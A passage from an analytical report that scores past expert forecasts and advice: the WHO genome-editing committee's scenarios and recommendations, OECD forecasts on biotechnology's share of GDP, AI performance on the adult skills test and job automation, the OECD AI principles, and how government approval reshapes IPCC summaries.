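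No clinic is publicly known to offer heritable editing of the kind in the scenario. A close parallel is "three-person IVF", which replaces a mother's faulty mitochondria, the cell's power supply, with those of a donor. An investigation by the health news site STAT in late 2026 found that fertility clinics in countries without regulation now routinely offer it, although the United States prohibits it. The committee already knew that parts of the fertility industry worked this way, so its scenario extended an existing practice to a new technique. That was a sensible method, and the scenario may still prove accurate.

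In May 2025 doctors in Philadelphia reported that they had treated a baby boy with an editing therapy designed for him alone. He had a rare liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood, and the team had designed, tested and delivered the therapy in about six months. None of the committee's seven cases involves a therapy made for one patient. The sickle-cell, Huntington's and cystic fibrosis cases all concern trials with a group of participants, and many of the questions the committee attached to them, such as whether to have a comparison group, make no sense for a single patient.

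The registry has the same gap. It collects records of clinical trials, and the boy's doctors treated him outside a trial, under American rules for individual patients who have no other option.

The committee could have thought of this. In 2019 doctors described milasen, a drug made for a single girl with a fatal brain disease. Although milasen was not a genome-editing therapy, it raised the same problem of how to regulate a medicine that only one person will ever take. The committee's commissioned report on the state of the science also covered base editing, the method the Philadelphia team used. The omission is more serious than the mistake about the clinic, because single-patient editing is already helping people and regulators have to decide how to handle the next cases.

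### What became of the recommendations

| Recommendation | State by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Registry of clinical trials | Running since 2019, still described as a pilot |
| Registry of laboratory research on embryos | Still planned |
| Confidential reporting of suspicious research | Absent from the WHO's overview of its work on genome editing |
| Review of the recommendations, to start by July 2024 | No report published by the end of 2025 |
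| Update of the framework at least every three years | No new edition on the WHO's overview |

*Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework* (Borham, Elgarhy and colleagues, 2026), a review of policy with a focus on Africa, is the source for the claim that the report is missing. The committee had allowed three years for the review to begin and up to 18 months to complete it, so the review could have run until January 2026 and was still within the limit at the end of 2025. But the WHO's overview still presents the 2021 reports as its current guidance, which suggests that the review either did not happen or produced nothing public.

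A shortage of money is a plausible reason for the review's delay. The committee twice warned against giving the WHO tasks without funds, and the United States, long one of the WHO's largest contributors, announced its withdrawal in January 2025. That announcement came six months after the review should have started, so it cannot explain the delay on its own.

The registry is the one recommendation with a measurable result. Borham and colleagues count 93 studies registered since 2015 that mention gene editing, 48 of them since 2021. Registration is voluntary, and nobody independently checks whether researchers comply. In August 2026, WHO's *Human Genome Editing Registry* page still described the extension to laboratory work on embryos as still to come. The two embryo-editing companies have reached or are approaching that stage.

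The overview does not mention a reporting channel. This is weaker evidence, since the WHO might run one without mentioning it there, but a channel is of little use if worried colleagues cannot find it.

### Whether a late committee can still set the rules

The best defence of the committee is that, although it came too late for He's experiment, its norms could still shape later practice because the procedure is still rare. Three edited children are known to have been born, all from He's project, and no country allows the procedure.

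The norm has held so far. The Center for Genetics and Society's *WHO Asserts Leadership on Human Genome Editing* cites a count by committee member Françoise Baylis and her colleague Timothy Krahn, who found that 70 countries prohibited heritable editing and none permitted it. Preventive's reported search for a host country is evidence that these rules matter. Since no country expressly permits the procedure, the company would have to find one whose law is silent or unclear.

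Most of the rules are older than the committee's reports, though, so the committee can't take much credit for them. The American restriction dates from 2015. In March 2021, four months before the reports appeared, China made it a crime to implant an edited embryo, and the scandal over He is enough to explain that. At most, the committee reinforced a position that most governments with a policy already held.

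South Africa is a better test, because it acted after the reports. In 2024 its research ethics council issued guidelines that created a regulated route for research on heritable editing and anticipated possible use in patients. The council had consulted only research ethics committees. Academics objected to the prospect of children with edited genomes, and the council revoked the guidelines in July 2025.

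Borham and colleagues blame the narrow consultation for leaving the guidelines politically vulnerable. The WHO committee had urged governments to involve the public widely in such decisions, so South Africa's experience supports its advice. But the advice had little influence there three years later, even though a South African bioethicist had served on the committee.

In May 2025 several international gene-therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing, a step the committee had declined to recommend in 2019.

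The defence should work best for ordinary treatments that affect only the patient, since the committee reported more than two years before the first one, Casgevy, reached the market. De Vries and Baylis, both members, stressed that earlier international reports had omitted many of the framework's commitments, such as solidarity and global health justice. The committee asked the Director-General to make a statement on fair access, giving sickle-cell disease as an example of a priority, and asked the WHO to encourage patent holders to scale their fees to each country's income. Casgevy still went on sale at $2.2 million. Patent fees are only part of that price, and the committee had no influence over the companies that set the rest.

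## Dated forecasts: the OECD on biotechnology and on AI skills

The WHO committee attached no dates to its invented cases, so people can argue indefinitely about whether they came true. The OECD has sometimes made dated forecasts. In 2009 its staff estimated how much biotechnology would contribute to rich economies by 2030, and in 2021 it asked computer scientists whether AI would pass its test of adult skills by 2026. The AI forecast came true early. The biotechnology forecast looks much too high on the narrowest measure, but its definition is loose enough that someone could still defend the forecast.

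### Biotechnology's share of the economy in 2030

Anthony Arundel and David Sawaya estimated in the OECD's *The Bioeconomy to 2030* (2009) that biotechnology could contribute "up to approximately 2.7% of GDP" in OECD countries by 2030. The report was based on an eighteen-month project that finished at the end of 2008. They estimated that the share in the mid-2000s was probably less than 1%, so it would have to roughly triple in 25 years to reach 2.7%.

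Arundel and Sawaya had an unusual advantage because regulators require field trials of engineered crops and clinical trials of drugs. The records of these trials show what might reach the market five to seven years later, and Arundel and Sawaya used them to work out which products were likely by 2015. They then extended the forecast to 2030, assuming steady technical progress and "business as usual" policy, and estimated how much of each sector's output would involve biotechnology.

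A reader can calculate each sector's size from the published shares by dividing the sector's contribution to GDP by the portion that biotechnology was expected to account for.

| Sector | Output involving biotechnology in 2030 | Share of the 2.7% | Contribution to GDP | Implied size of sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry (chemicals and similar products) | 35% | 39% | 1.05% | 3.0% of GDP |
| Agriculture | 50% | 36% | 0.97% | 1.9% of GDP |
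| Health (drugs and diagnostics) | 80% | 25% | 0.68% | 0.8% of GDP |
| Total | | 100% | 2.7% | About 5.8% of GDP |

The total matches the 5.8% of American GDP that these sectors accounted for in 2004, according to the same book. So the forecast seems to keep the sectors at about their 2004 size and predict only how far biotechnology would spread within them. It also seems to count a maize field in full if the breeder used DNA markers to choose the parent plants, however little that added to the harvest.

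The OECD's estimate of "up to" 2.7% is hard to prove wrong. A result of 1% would fall within the estimate, and a result of 4% could be attributed to omissions, because the OECD said its figures underestimated the potential by leaving out biofuels, applications nobody could yet imagine, and benefits that are hard to price, such as longer lives.

### What the data of 2025 and 2026 show

The figures for Europe depend almost entirely on what is counted. The European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2026) puts biotechnology's contribution to the EU economy in 2022 at €38.1 billion. That is about 0.24% of GDP, less than a tenth of the forecast share. The Commission describes it as 1.58% of the industrial sector, which is easy to misread as a share of the whole economy. Using a far broader definition, the European Commission (2025) estimated that sectors relevant to the bioeconomy produced €1.9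 trillion to €2.7 trillion in 2023, or 11% to 16% of GDP.

Neither the narrow figure nor the broad one is a fair test of the forecast. The narrow figure leaves out most of the value of crops and chemicals that biotechnology only helped to produce, while the broad one covers much more than biotechnology. The forecast also covered the whole OECD, including the United States, whose biotechnology industry is larger than Europe's.

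Growth is a better comparison because it depends more on a consistent definition than a perfect one. EuropaBio's *Biotech as a critical economic asset for Europe* (2025) reports that the industry's output almost doubled between 2008 and 2022. The EU economy grew by roughly 40% in money terms over those years, so biotechnology's share rose by a little over a third. The Commission's €38.1 billion comes from the same study, so the two figures don't confirm each other, but EuropaBio is the industry's own association and has no obvious reason to understate the industry's size. EuropaBio's newest edition, published in November 2026, gives a record €42.2 billion, which doesn't change the comparison much.

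The forecast also got the mix of sectors wrong, at least for Europe. Arundel and Sawaya expected health to supply only a quarter of biotechnology's output in 2030. Because 87% of companies' biotechnology research spending in 2003 had gone to health, they saw a mismatch and urged governments to put more money into industry and agriculture. In the EU, health is still the dominant part of biotechnology and provides about 77% of its jobs, so companies' spending turned out to be a better guide than the forecast.

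### Where the forecast went wrong

The OECD projected that biochemicals, excluding drugs, could grow from 1.8% of all chemical production in 2005 to between 12% and 20% in 2015. A 2019 study by the European Commission's research centre found that bio-based products made up about 3% of output across ten groups of chemicals in the EU. The measures differ, but not by enough to explain a gap that large. Since the 2030 estimate built on the products expected by 2015, the error carried over into its figure for the largest of the three sectors.

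Industrial products don't leave the kind of regulatory records that drugs and engineered crops do, so the OECD relied on past trends in discoveries, production and employment. It had the least data on industrial biotechnology, the sector it gave the most weight. It also expected fossil fuels to become more expensive over the long term, which would have helped plant-based chemicals compete. But American shale drilling made natural gas cheap, and the price of oil fell from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to under $40 at the end of 2015.

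The projection for crops is nearly impossible to score. The OECD projected that by 2015 about half the world's output of major crops would come from varieties developed with some form of biotechnology. Engineered varieties covered about 83% of the soybean area that year and 29% of the maize area, but almost no wheat or rice. Whether the total reached half depends on how many conventional varieties breeders had developed with DNA markers, which they don't have to report.

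Arundel and Sawaya also listed products with a "high probability of reaching the market by 2030". Many have arrived, though often on a small scale.

| Product on the 2009 list | State by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Plant and animal breeding with DNA markers | Routine |
| Crops that tolerate drought and other stresses | Engineered maize on sale in the United States since 2013; engineered wheat grown in Argentina |
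| Staple crops with added vitamins | The Philippines approved vitamin A rice in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in 2024 |
| Regenerative medicine for diabetes | US regulators approved a treatment using donated cells in 2023; few patients have received it |
| Fuels from grasses, wood and other inedible plant matter | A US law set a target of 16 billion gallons for 2022; regulators cut it to 0.63 billion, nearly all of it biogas |
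| A larger market share for bioplastics, especially in niches | Still under 1% of plastics |

The list did better than the GDP estimate partly because "reaching the market" is a lenient test, which a single approved product can pass. The list did not mention gene editing, which became cheap and easy after 2012 and is probably the most important development in the field since the book appeared.

The book's best foresight was in one of its two "fictional" scenarios, in which the OECD imagined that cheap renewable electricity and better batteries could let electric cars outcompete biofuels. In 2009, the models behind the IPCC's scenarios were projecting only a slow fall in the cost of solar power. By 2024, more than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide were electric. But the OECD attached no probability to the scenario, so a minister who read the book had little reason to give it more weight than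 the "probable" future.

The project's funders also sat on its steering group. Most were government bodies, but they included the enzyme maker Novozymes and the chemical company Evonik Degussa, which stood to gain from more support for industrial biotechnology. There is no evidence that they influenced the estimate. The report warned that predictions about technology are "often far off the mark" and that many of its own might not come true.

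### Could a computer pass the adult skills test?

The OECD's work on AI was much narrower. Its Survey of Adult Skills tests working-age people in many countries on literacy, numeracy and solving problems with a computer. The questions involve practical tasks, such as finding a fact on a web page or reading a number off a chart. In 2016 Stuart Elliott, an American researcher working for the OECD, showed the questions to 11 computer scientists and asked which ones computers could answer. He told them to assume a year of development using existing techniques and a budget of up to $1 million.

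This is a good way to ask experts about a technology because the questions already exist, thousands of adults have answered them, and anyone can later run the test on a real system. Elliott (2017), in *Computers and the Future of Skill Demand*, compared the experts' ratings with workers' scores. The main result, as summarised in Education and Employers' *Can computers perform workplace tasks better than people?*, was that only 13% of workers used these skills daily at a higher level than computers could manage.

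The study also made projections for 2026, but these came from only three of the computer scientists, according to the OECD's chapter on the ratings, *Assessment of computer capabilities to answer questions*.

The OECD repeated the exercise in 2021 and published the results in *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023). Eleven computer scientists again rated the questions, and four specialists in mathematical reasoning joined them for numeracy. The OECD dropped the problem-solving test.

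| Test | Share of questions AI could answer in 2021, according to most experts | Change since 2016 | Prediction for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literacy | About 80% | Up by about 25 percentage points | The whole test |
| Numeracy | About two-thirds | No rise | The whole test |

The experts disagreed far more about numeracy than about literacy. Some pictured a separate program for each type of question, and they gave higher ratings than those who pictured one system that had to handle every type. A panel can therefore appear to disagree about the state of a technology when its members are interpreting the task differently.

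The prediction for 2026 was right. The evidence is indirect but leaves little doubt. Nobody appears to have published results for the latest models on the survey's questions, most of which are confidential. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 710 out of 800 on the reading and writing half of the SAT, the American university entrance test, and 700 on the maths half. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The best models of 2026 are stronger, and the survey's hardest questions are far easier than an Olympiad problem.

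If anything, the experts were too cautious. The OECD published their forecast within weeks of GPT-4's release, so by the time governments could read it, AI had probably already made most of the predicted progress. The forecast was still useful because it had a date, a named test and a definite result. It was also fairly easy to make, because the experts already thought AI could do most of the test, and forecasts about software tend to be more accurate than others.

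The forecast was also narrow. A system that answers every question in the survey can't necessarily do the job of a person who answers the same questions, since jobs also involve working with people, handling objects and dealing with situations that tests don't include. The OECD addressed that problem separately when it estimated how many jobs machines could take over.

### Nine per cent, fourteen per cent and forty-seven per cent

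In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University started the argument by estimating that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. They had machine-learning researchers judge whether 70 occupations could be automated. They then trained an algorithm on those judgements, using data on what each occupation requires, and applied it to 702 occupations. If an occupation's probability of automation was above 70%, they counted every job in it as high-risk.

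The last step is the weak one, because people with the same job title do different things. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping and accounting clerks a 98% chance of automation. In a 2016 OECD working paper, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn pointed out that only 24% of these clerks did their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact, both of which are hard to automate.

Arntz and her colleagues used the Survey of Adult Skills, which also asks people what they do at work, to estimate the risk for each worker instead of each occupation. The share of jobs at high risk fell to 9%, both in the United States and on average across 21 OECD countries. Almost the entire drop from 47% came from this change of method, since the judgements about what machines can do were the same.

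Two years later Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini, writing for the OECD, put the figure at 14% across 32 countries. They also worked from individual tasks, but went back to Frey and Osborne's original 70 occupations and used the survey's large Canadian sample to match them in finer detail. They found that a further 32% of jobs could change substantially. Their 14% is much closer to the 9% estimate than to Frey and Osborne's 47%.

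The three estimates covered what machines could technically do, not when companies would use them or how many people would lose their jobs. None was strictly a forecast, so the OECD's lower figures can't be called better forecasts. Frey and Osborne suggested "perhaps a decade or two", and the OECD's papers gave no date. Lichtenberg (2026), in *OECD warns of ‘scarring effects,’ recession scenarios*, reported that the OECD had found "no signs of widespread labour displacement" from AI, but this neither confirmed nor refuted any of the estimates.

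Frey and Osborne treated creative work, social skills and physical dexterity as the main obstacles to automation. The 2016 and 2018 papers corrected how Frey and Osborne added up the risks but largely kept this view. Generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, has since made creative work a much weaker obstacle. In 2023 the OECD, using new expert ratings that took recent AI into account, estimated that 27% of jobs were in occupations at high risk of automation.

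### Principles written before generative AI

In May 2019 the OECD Council adopted a Recommendation on AI, which contained the first AI principles agreed between governments. Under these principles, AI systems should be fair, transparent, robust and accountable, and should respect human rights. The principles have to fit later technologies even though they contain no predictions, and most of the 2019 wording was general enough to do so.

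The most precise part of the 2019 text, its definition of an AI system, was the part that became outdated. It described a system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives that people have set. Three years later ChatGPT was writing essays, which fit none of those categories. In November 2023 the Council added "content" to the list and dropped the condition that people must define the objectives, since a general-purpose model may get objectives from its training data or from a user's request.

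A wider revision followed in May 2024. Governments added wording on misinformation that AI amplifies, and asked for ways to override, repair or safely shut down systems that behave in undesired ways. The omission of misinformation in 2019 is hard to excuse, because the risk was already visible. Three months before the Council adopted the principles, OpenAI had withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2, citing the risk that people would use it to produce fake news, and realistic fake videos had been circulating since 2017.

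Still, the principles needed only a few amendments, and the revision came eighteen months after ChatGPT's release, which is quick for a text that needs every member's consent. It helped that a definition is easy to fix once everyone can see what it leaves out. The correction came in time for the EU to use a very similar definition in its AI Act.

### Measuring AI now and imagining it in 2030

The OECD has since put more effort into describing what AI can already do. In June 2025 it released a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators, which the OECD's *From PISA to AI* presents as a response to the lack of a systematic measure useful to policymakers. More than 50 experts worked on the indicators for five years. According to the OECD, they rate AI on nine human abilities, from language to the manipulation of objects, with a five-level scale for each. At level five, AI matches the full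 range of human ability. In 2025 the OECD rated AI no higher than level three on any of the nine.

The indicators can make forecasts easier to score, as the adult skills test did, though they are not forecasts themselves. The OECD spent five years building them, which is a long time for a measure of something that changes every few months, and the ratings will mislead ministries unless the OECD updates them often. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* describes an index that uses them to compare AI's level on each of the nine abilities with the level an occupation requires. The index shows how far AI still is from being able to do a job, whereas the older question was whether it could.

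*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (February 2026), used the indicators to describe four plausible futures, ranging from stalled to accelerated progress. The paper contributed to the International AI Safety Report, a separate assessment by an international panel, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*.

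Scenarios that range from stalled to accelerated progress will almost certainly include the actual outcome, so they are not very informative. The indicators help a little, because in 2030 someone could rate AI on the same nine scales and see which scenario came closest. Progress in the ten months since February already makes the stalled scenario look unlikely. A government preparing for 2030 would learn more if Hobbs and colleagues gave a probability for each of the four scenarios, even if they were unsure of the numbers.

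### How the OECD scored its own economic forecasts

The OECD publishes forecasts of economic growth twice a year, and in February 2014 it published a review of its forecasting errors during the financial crisis. According to *CFO*, a magazine for finance executives, the growth forecasts that the OECD issued each May for the following year were on average 1.4 percentage points too high between 2007 and 2012. That error equals most of a year's growth for economies that usually grow by about 2% a year.

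The forecasters missed the depth of the recession and then overestimated the recovery. To Vima's *OECD admits mistakes in its estimations during the financial crisis* (2014) also reports that errors were larger for countries more exposed to shocks from abroad.

*OECD Forecasts During and After the Financial Crisis* also reports that an important cause of the errors was the OECD's repeated assumption that the euro crisis would stabilise or ease. Growth fell furthest short of the forecasts in European countries where governments had to pay more to borrow than the forecasters had assumed. As with the cost of solar power, the forecasters had chosen the assumption themselves, and it kept being wrong in the same direction.

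The OECD then began using indices of financial conditions and started work on bringing banks more fully into its models, according to *External agencies forecast evaluations* by the OBR, Britain's official budget forecaster.

Part of the problem was already known. *How do the OECD Growth Projections for the G7 Economies Perform?*, a 2007 review by OECD staff, found that growth forecasts for the year ahead were too high on average, mainly because forecasters overpredicted growth during slowdowns. The forecasts were also poor at anticipating turning points, and spring forecasts for the following year were much less informative than autumn ones. Forecasters then made the same errors on a larger scale in the crisis. Publishing an evaluation therefore doesn't guarantee that forecasters will fix the problems it identifies, although probably no method would have predicted a recession of that size.

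Economic forecasts are much easier to review than technology forecasts because national statistics offices publish the outcomes within months, everyone accepts roughly the same definition of GDP, and there are enough forecasts to calculate an average error. The OECD doesn't seem to have published a similar review of *The Bioeconomy to 2030*. It could do one once the 2030 data are in, but it would first have to decide which crops, drugs and chemicals count as biotechnology, a decision it would have been better to make in 2009.

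## Approval by governments: what negotiation changes in a finding

OECD committees can hold up a draft before its release. Delegates to the IPCC and IPBES go further and rewrite the summary sentence by sentence, with the authors in the room. They can delete a finding, soften it, add to it, or delay it until the decision it concerns has passed. Additions are by far the most common change. Deletions tend to happen where a sentence touches on something that governments are negotiating elsewhere, usually under the UN climate convention.

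### When delegates disagree

Kari De Pryck, who observed IPCC sessions from 2014 to 2022, describes in *Governmental approval* how the IPCC handles a sentence that some delegations dislike. If only a few object, the chair sends them to talk to the authors in a "huddle" at the back of the room. If many object, the chair sets up a contact group, a separate meeting run by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. If that fails, the rules let the IPCC record the disagreement in the summary, for example in a footnote. Governments dislike being named there and usually ask for a note in the minutes instead. Alternatively, everyone can agree to delete the sentence.

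The authors have some power too, because the IPCC would face severe criticism if it changed a finding without their consent, and they can walk out. John Broome, a philosopher who was a lead author, recalls that delegates came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice from the 2014 synthesis report. When the authors threatened to resign, the delegates suddenly became more cooperative, and the two sides reached a deal the next day.

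### Deletion: Berlin, 2014

In April 2014, delegates met in Berlin to approve the summary of the IPCC's report on cutting emissions. The draft included figures that grouped countries by income, whereas the climate convention divides them into developed and developing and puts heavier obligations on the developed ones. Grouping by income would have drawn attention to upper-middle-income countries such as China, where emissions had grown fastest, during the talks that led to the Paris Agreement.

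*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) reports that the summary lost three figures and ten figure panels that showed emissions by region or income group. Saudi Arabia, India and eleven other countries still entered reservations about the income groupings in the report, according to the minutes of the session (IPCC, 2014).

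The section on international cooperation lost even more. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who shared responsibility for drafting it, described the night in a letter published as *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014). A contact group started work at about 11 p.m. with two hours to find acceptable text. Several of its members, perhaps most, were also negotiators under the climate convention, and they would not accept anything that conflicted with their negotiating positions. The group cut almost 75% of the section, sometimes removing an example because one or two countries objected, and the plenary approved the rest at about 3 a.m.

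The co-chairs replied in the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2* (2014) that the authors had agreed to the final text and that the deleted findings were still in the chapters and the longer Technical Summary. The second point is stronger, because authors will usually accept a thin section if the alternative is no section.

Two groups of authors discussed the country groupings in *Science* that July and leaned towards different remedies. David Victor and colleagues wanted the IPCC to give more prominence to the chapters and Technical Summaries, which governments do not edit line by line. Navroz Dubash and colleagues wanted IPCC authors to work more closely with governments, so that they could foresee how delegates would read a chart. Ottmar Edenhofer, one of the co-chairs, thought procedure was a minor issue. According to PIK's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking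 of policy assessments* (2014), he thought the real difficulty was that facts and values mix in any policy assessment.

Whether a passage survives government approval does not depend on its subject alone. In 2014 the IPCC drafted two boxes on Article 2 of the climate convention, which sets the goal of avoiding dangerous climate change. Delegates approved the box in the impacts summary and made it a third longer, but dropped the one in the synthesis summary because they could not agree on it. Raman (2014) reports in *No consensus on key messages from IPCC to UNFCCC* that the argument helped to push the session a day over schedule. Mach and colleagues attribute some of the difference to how well the scientist in the chair manages the discussion.

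These deletions all concerned who is responsible for emissions, what counts as dangerous or how well treaties have worked, not which technologies were coming.

### Softening: fossil fuels with capture

In 2021, Unearthed, Greenpeace's journalism unit, obtained government comments on a draft of the next mitigation report. According to Greenpeace's *Fossil fuel producing countries pushing back against climate action*, Australia, Saudi Arabia and the oil exporters' group OPEC pressed the authors to delete or weaken the conclusion that the world must rapidly phase out fossil fuels, and wanted a bigger role for carbon capture. DW's *Leaks show attempts to water down UN climate report* reports that Iran and Japan also argued for capture, and that Brazil and Argentina wanted the authors to remove passages on the climate benefits of eating less meat.

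The leak shows what governments asked for, but they did not necessarily get it. Authors can refuse a request, although they have to answer every comment.

The summary that governments approved in April 2022 relies on carbon capture and storage (CCS). It lists "fossil fuels with CCS" beside renewables as very low- or zero-carbon energy sources. It also describes future net-zero energy systems as making minimal use of "unabated" fossil fuels. A footnote gives the capture of 90% or more of a power plant's carbon dioxide as an example of abatement. On diet, the approved phrase was "balanced, sustainable healthy diets", which a beef exporter could accept.

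The qualifier about capture is accurate, because a gas plant that buried nearly all its carbon dioxide would do much less harm. But the sentence then depends on a technology that companies had mostly failed to build, and a minister could read it as permission to approve a gas plant now and fit capture later. Delegates also approved a sentence stating that carbon capture was far behind the modelled pathways, so a careful reader of the document could see the problem. How much of the wording came from the delegates is unclear, since the models had relied on carbon capture for years.

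Authors soften some findings before any delegate sees the text. De Pryck describes authors checking whether a statement would cross a government's "red line", which can lead to self-censorship. *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, written partly from one lead author's experience, says that authors may also avoid clear statements in response to critical review comments. Comparing drafts cannot detect statements that authors decided not to write.

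IPBES summaries go through the same procedure, and the best-studied dispute there was about a term. The political scientists Hannah Hughes and Alice Vadrot analysed the approval of the pollination summary in 2016, where delegates and authors struggled over "biocultural diversity", meaning the ties between the variety of cultures and of living things. Delegates at both bodies consider how different audiences could interpret a term and whether it already appears in policy documents elsewhere. This is a sensible precaution for diplomats, but it puts new subjects such as emerging technologies at a disadvantage because they have few agreed terms.

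### Addition: the usual result

Mach and colleagues provide the best systematic evidence. They counted the words in all eight summaries from the IPCC's fourth and fifth assessments, both in the draft sent to governments and in the approved version. Every summary grew, by between 17% and 53%. The Berlin summary grew by 27% even though delegates had cut one section heavily, so its total length doesn't reveal that cut. Several of the most sensitive passages grew faster than the text around them.

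| Passage | Words in draft | Words approved | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown in warming (2013) | 54 | 128 | +137% |
| Global economic impacts (2014) | 113 | 259 | +129% |
| Cumulative emissions (2013) | 145 | 275 | +90% |
| Article 2 box, impacts summary (2014) | 445 | 593 | +33% |
| International cooperation (2014) | 677 | 233 | −66% |
| Article 2 box, synthesis summary (2014) | 156 | 0 | −100% |

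The passage on cumulative emissions shows how opposition can lengthen a finding. It set out the carbon budget, the idea that total emissions largely determine how much the planet warms. According to *Changing climate change*, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the passage, and it was reportedly the last part of the 2013 summary that delegates approved. Its authors had heard rumours of resistance and prepared for it. The finding stayed in the summary at nearly twice its original length and became the basis for much of later climate policy.

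Mach and colleagues also examined each change to the 2014 impacts summary. They found 886 revisions. The scientists who wrote the summary made 598 of these before the session, in response to written comments. The other 288 were made during the session and accounted for 46% of the growth in length. Mach and colleagues assigned each revision up to two purposes. The most common in the session were making the text more relevant to policy and adding examples, at 15% each. Adjusting how strongly a statement was qualified made up 6%, compared with 5% for the scientists' earlier revisions. This category is the study's closest measure of softening, and it suggests that delegates did not soften the text much more than the scientists did.

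There are two reasons for caution about the study. Christopher Field, who co-wrote it, had co-chaired the working group that wrote this summary, so he was classifying the motives for changes he had helped to negotiate. The approval was also fairly calm, with delegates and authors deleting 12 words for every 100 they added, compared with 33 in Berlin and 47 for the 2007 impacts summary.

De Pryck used ethnographic methods to study how governments and authors reached agreement on the 2014 synthesis. In *Intergovernmental Expert Consensus in the Making* (2021), she concludes that they agreed on the document as a whole, not on each statement, because everyone wanted to see their own perspective somewhere in it. Line-by-line approval is therefore weaker than it sounds, since a government may have accepted one sentence because it had won another.

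Neither study looked specifically at emerging technologies. But *Scientific Consensus and International Climate Cooperation* (Hai 2021), a preliminary paper, used a dataset of exchanges between governments and IPCC scientists and found that governments are most able to influence the reports where the science is uncertain. If that holds up, government approval should affect findings about a technology with no track record more than findings about measured temperatures.

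### Delay: the seventh assessment

A delay can make a report useless for its purpose without changing any of its text. Governments have failed six times in nearly three years to agree when the IPCC should publish the three main volumes of its seventh assessment. At the 2025 session in Lima, the delegation from Antigua and Barbuda pointed out that governments don't normally negotiate the timetable, according to Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history*. The timetable became contentious because of the 2028 global stocktake. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the October session lists India, Saudi Arabia, Kenya and Russia among the most vocal supporters of publishing the volumes on impacts and mitigation after it.

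Bomzan notes that the stocktake's technical phase, when experts and officials go through the evidence, finishes in June 2028. Under all four candidate schedules, only the physical science volume would be out by then. All four put the mitigation volume, which assesses solar power and carbon capture, last, at least two months after the impacts volume. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had said that publishing everything by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026, a deadline that governments will now miss.

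The dispute has also spread to the budget. Some countries objected to proposals because they thought the figures favoured a particular schedule. Skea called the partial budget agreed in December a "severe compromise" in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on that session.

The governments that want more time may well be sincere about including scientists from poorer countries. More than 30 African governments had warned that unreliable electricity and internet connections would make the December session hard to join online, and a negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten took part. But a slower schedule also suits any country that would rather not have a mitigation report available in 2028, and the public record does not show which motive is at work.

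### What happened to the chapters

Stavins wrote that approval left the chapters "completely untouched", which is nearly right, but the minutes of the Berlin session record changes to the full report to make it consistent with the approved summary. In 2022 the IPCC listed such edits to the mitigation report in a 35-page document.

Many of these edits concern labels. According to Third World Network, in 2022 the United States objected in plenary to a sentence that a contact group had already agreed, saying it came close to the kind of thing governments negotiate. Saudi Arabia and Bolivia defended the division into developed and developing countries. Delegates approved a change of regions, and the IPCC then updated the chapter's text and numbers to match. "Developed countries" became "developed countries (regions: North America; Europe; Australia, Japan, New Zealand)". Another edit replaced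 the title "Learning curves for renewable energy technologies" with one about falling unit costs and adoption. These changes affect how a reader groups the data but don't reverse any finding.

### Caution that comes from scientists

A cautious sentence in an IPCC summary may reflect the scientists' own caution rather than a government's edits. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama" because the habits of good science, such as restraint and scepticism, make them wary of alarming claims. In their view, this leads scientists to understate some risks even without pressure from politicians.

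Sea level is the clearest example of an omission that did not come from government delegates. In 2007 the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. It left out the possibility that ice sheets would start to flow faster, because models could not yet represent it. Six years later it included an estimate of faster flow, and the top of the range for a similar period was 82 centimetres.

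Scientists do not always err this way. Some past projections of warming were too high and others too low. A chapter of the 2007 assessment, but not the approved summary, also contained a claim that the Himalayas could lose all their glaciers within about 25 years. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* lists this among the events that led the IPCC to change its procedures.

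The dates of the drafts are the best way to tell whether cautious wording came from the scientists or from negotiation. If the wording is already in the chapter's first draft, and in journal articles that no government reviews, it probably came from the scientists. If it first appears between the final draft and the approved summary, and suits the countries that spoke up, it probably came from negotiation. By this test, the ice-sheet omission was scientific and the Berlin cuts were political. The high solar costs in the models also count as scientific, though old data and modelling habits explain them better than a reluctance to make dramatic claims. The test misclassifies self-censorship, which appears in early drafts even though governments cause it. Interviewing authors is probably the only way to find it.

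### Does approval bind governments?

The main argument for approval is that a government can't later disown what it has accepted. Rajendra Pachauri, then IPCC chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that all governments had approved the 2007 report and so had "full ownership of its contents". But ownership is uneven. Only 107 countries sent delegates to the 2014 session in Berlin, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014), and De Pryck finds that a small group usually dominates the discussion.

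The United States has twice helped to approve IPCC findings and then distanced itself from the report or the panel. In October 2018 it joined in approving the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming, but had a statement put in the minutes that approval did not mean endorsement of all the findings. Two months later it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to let the annual climate conference "welcome" the report. In January 2026, less than three years after American delegates helped to approve the IPCC's most recent synthesis, President Trump ordered the country to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC, IPBES and the climate convention.

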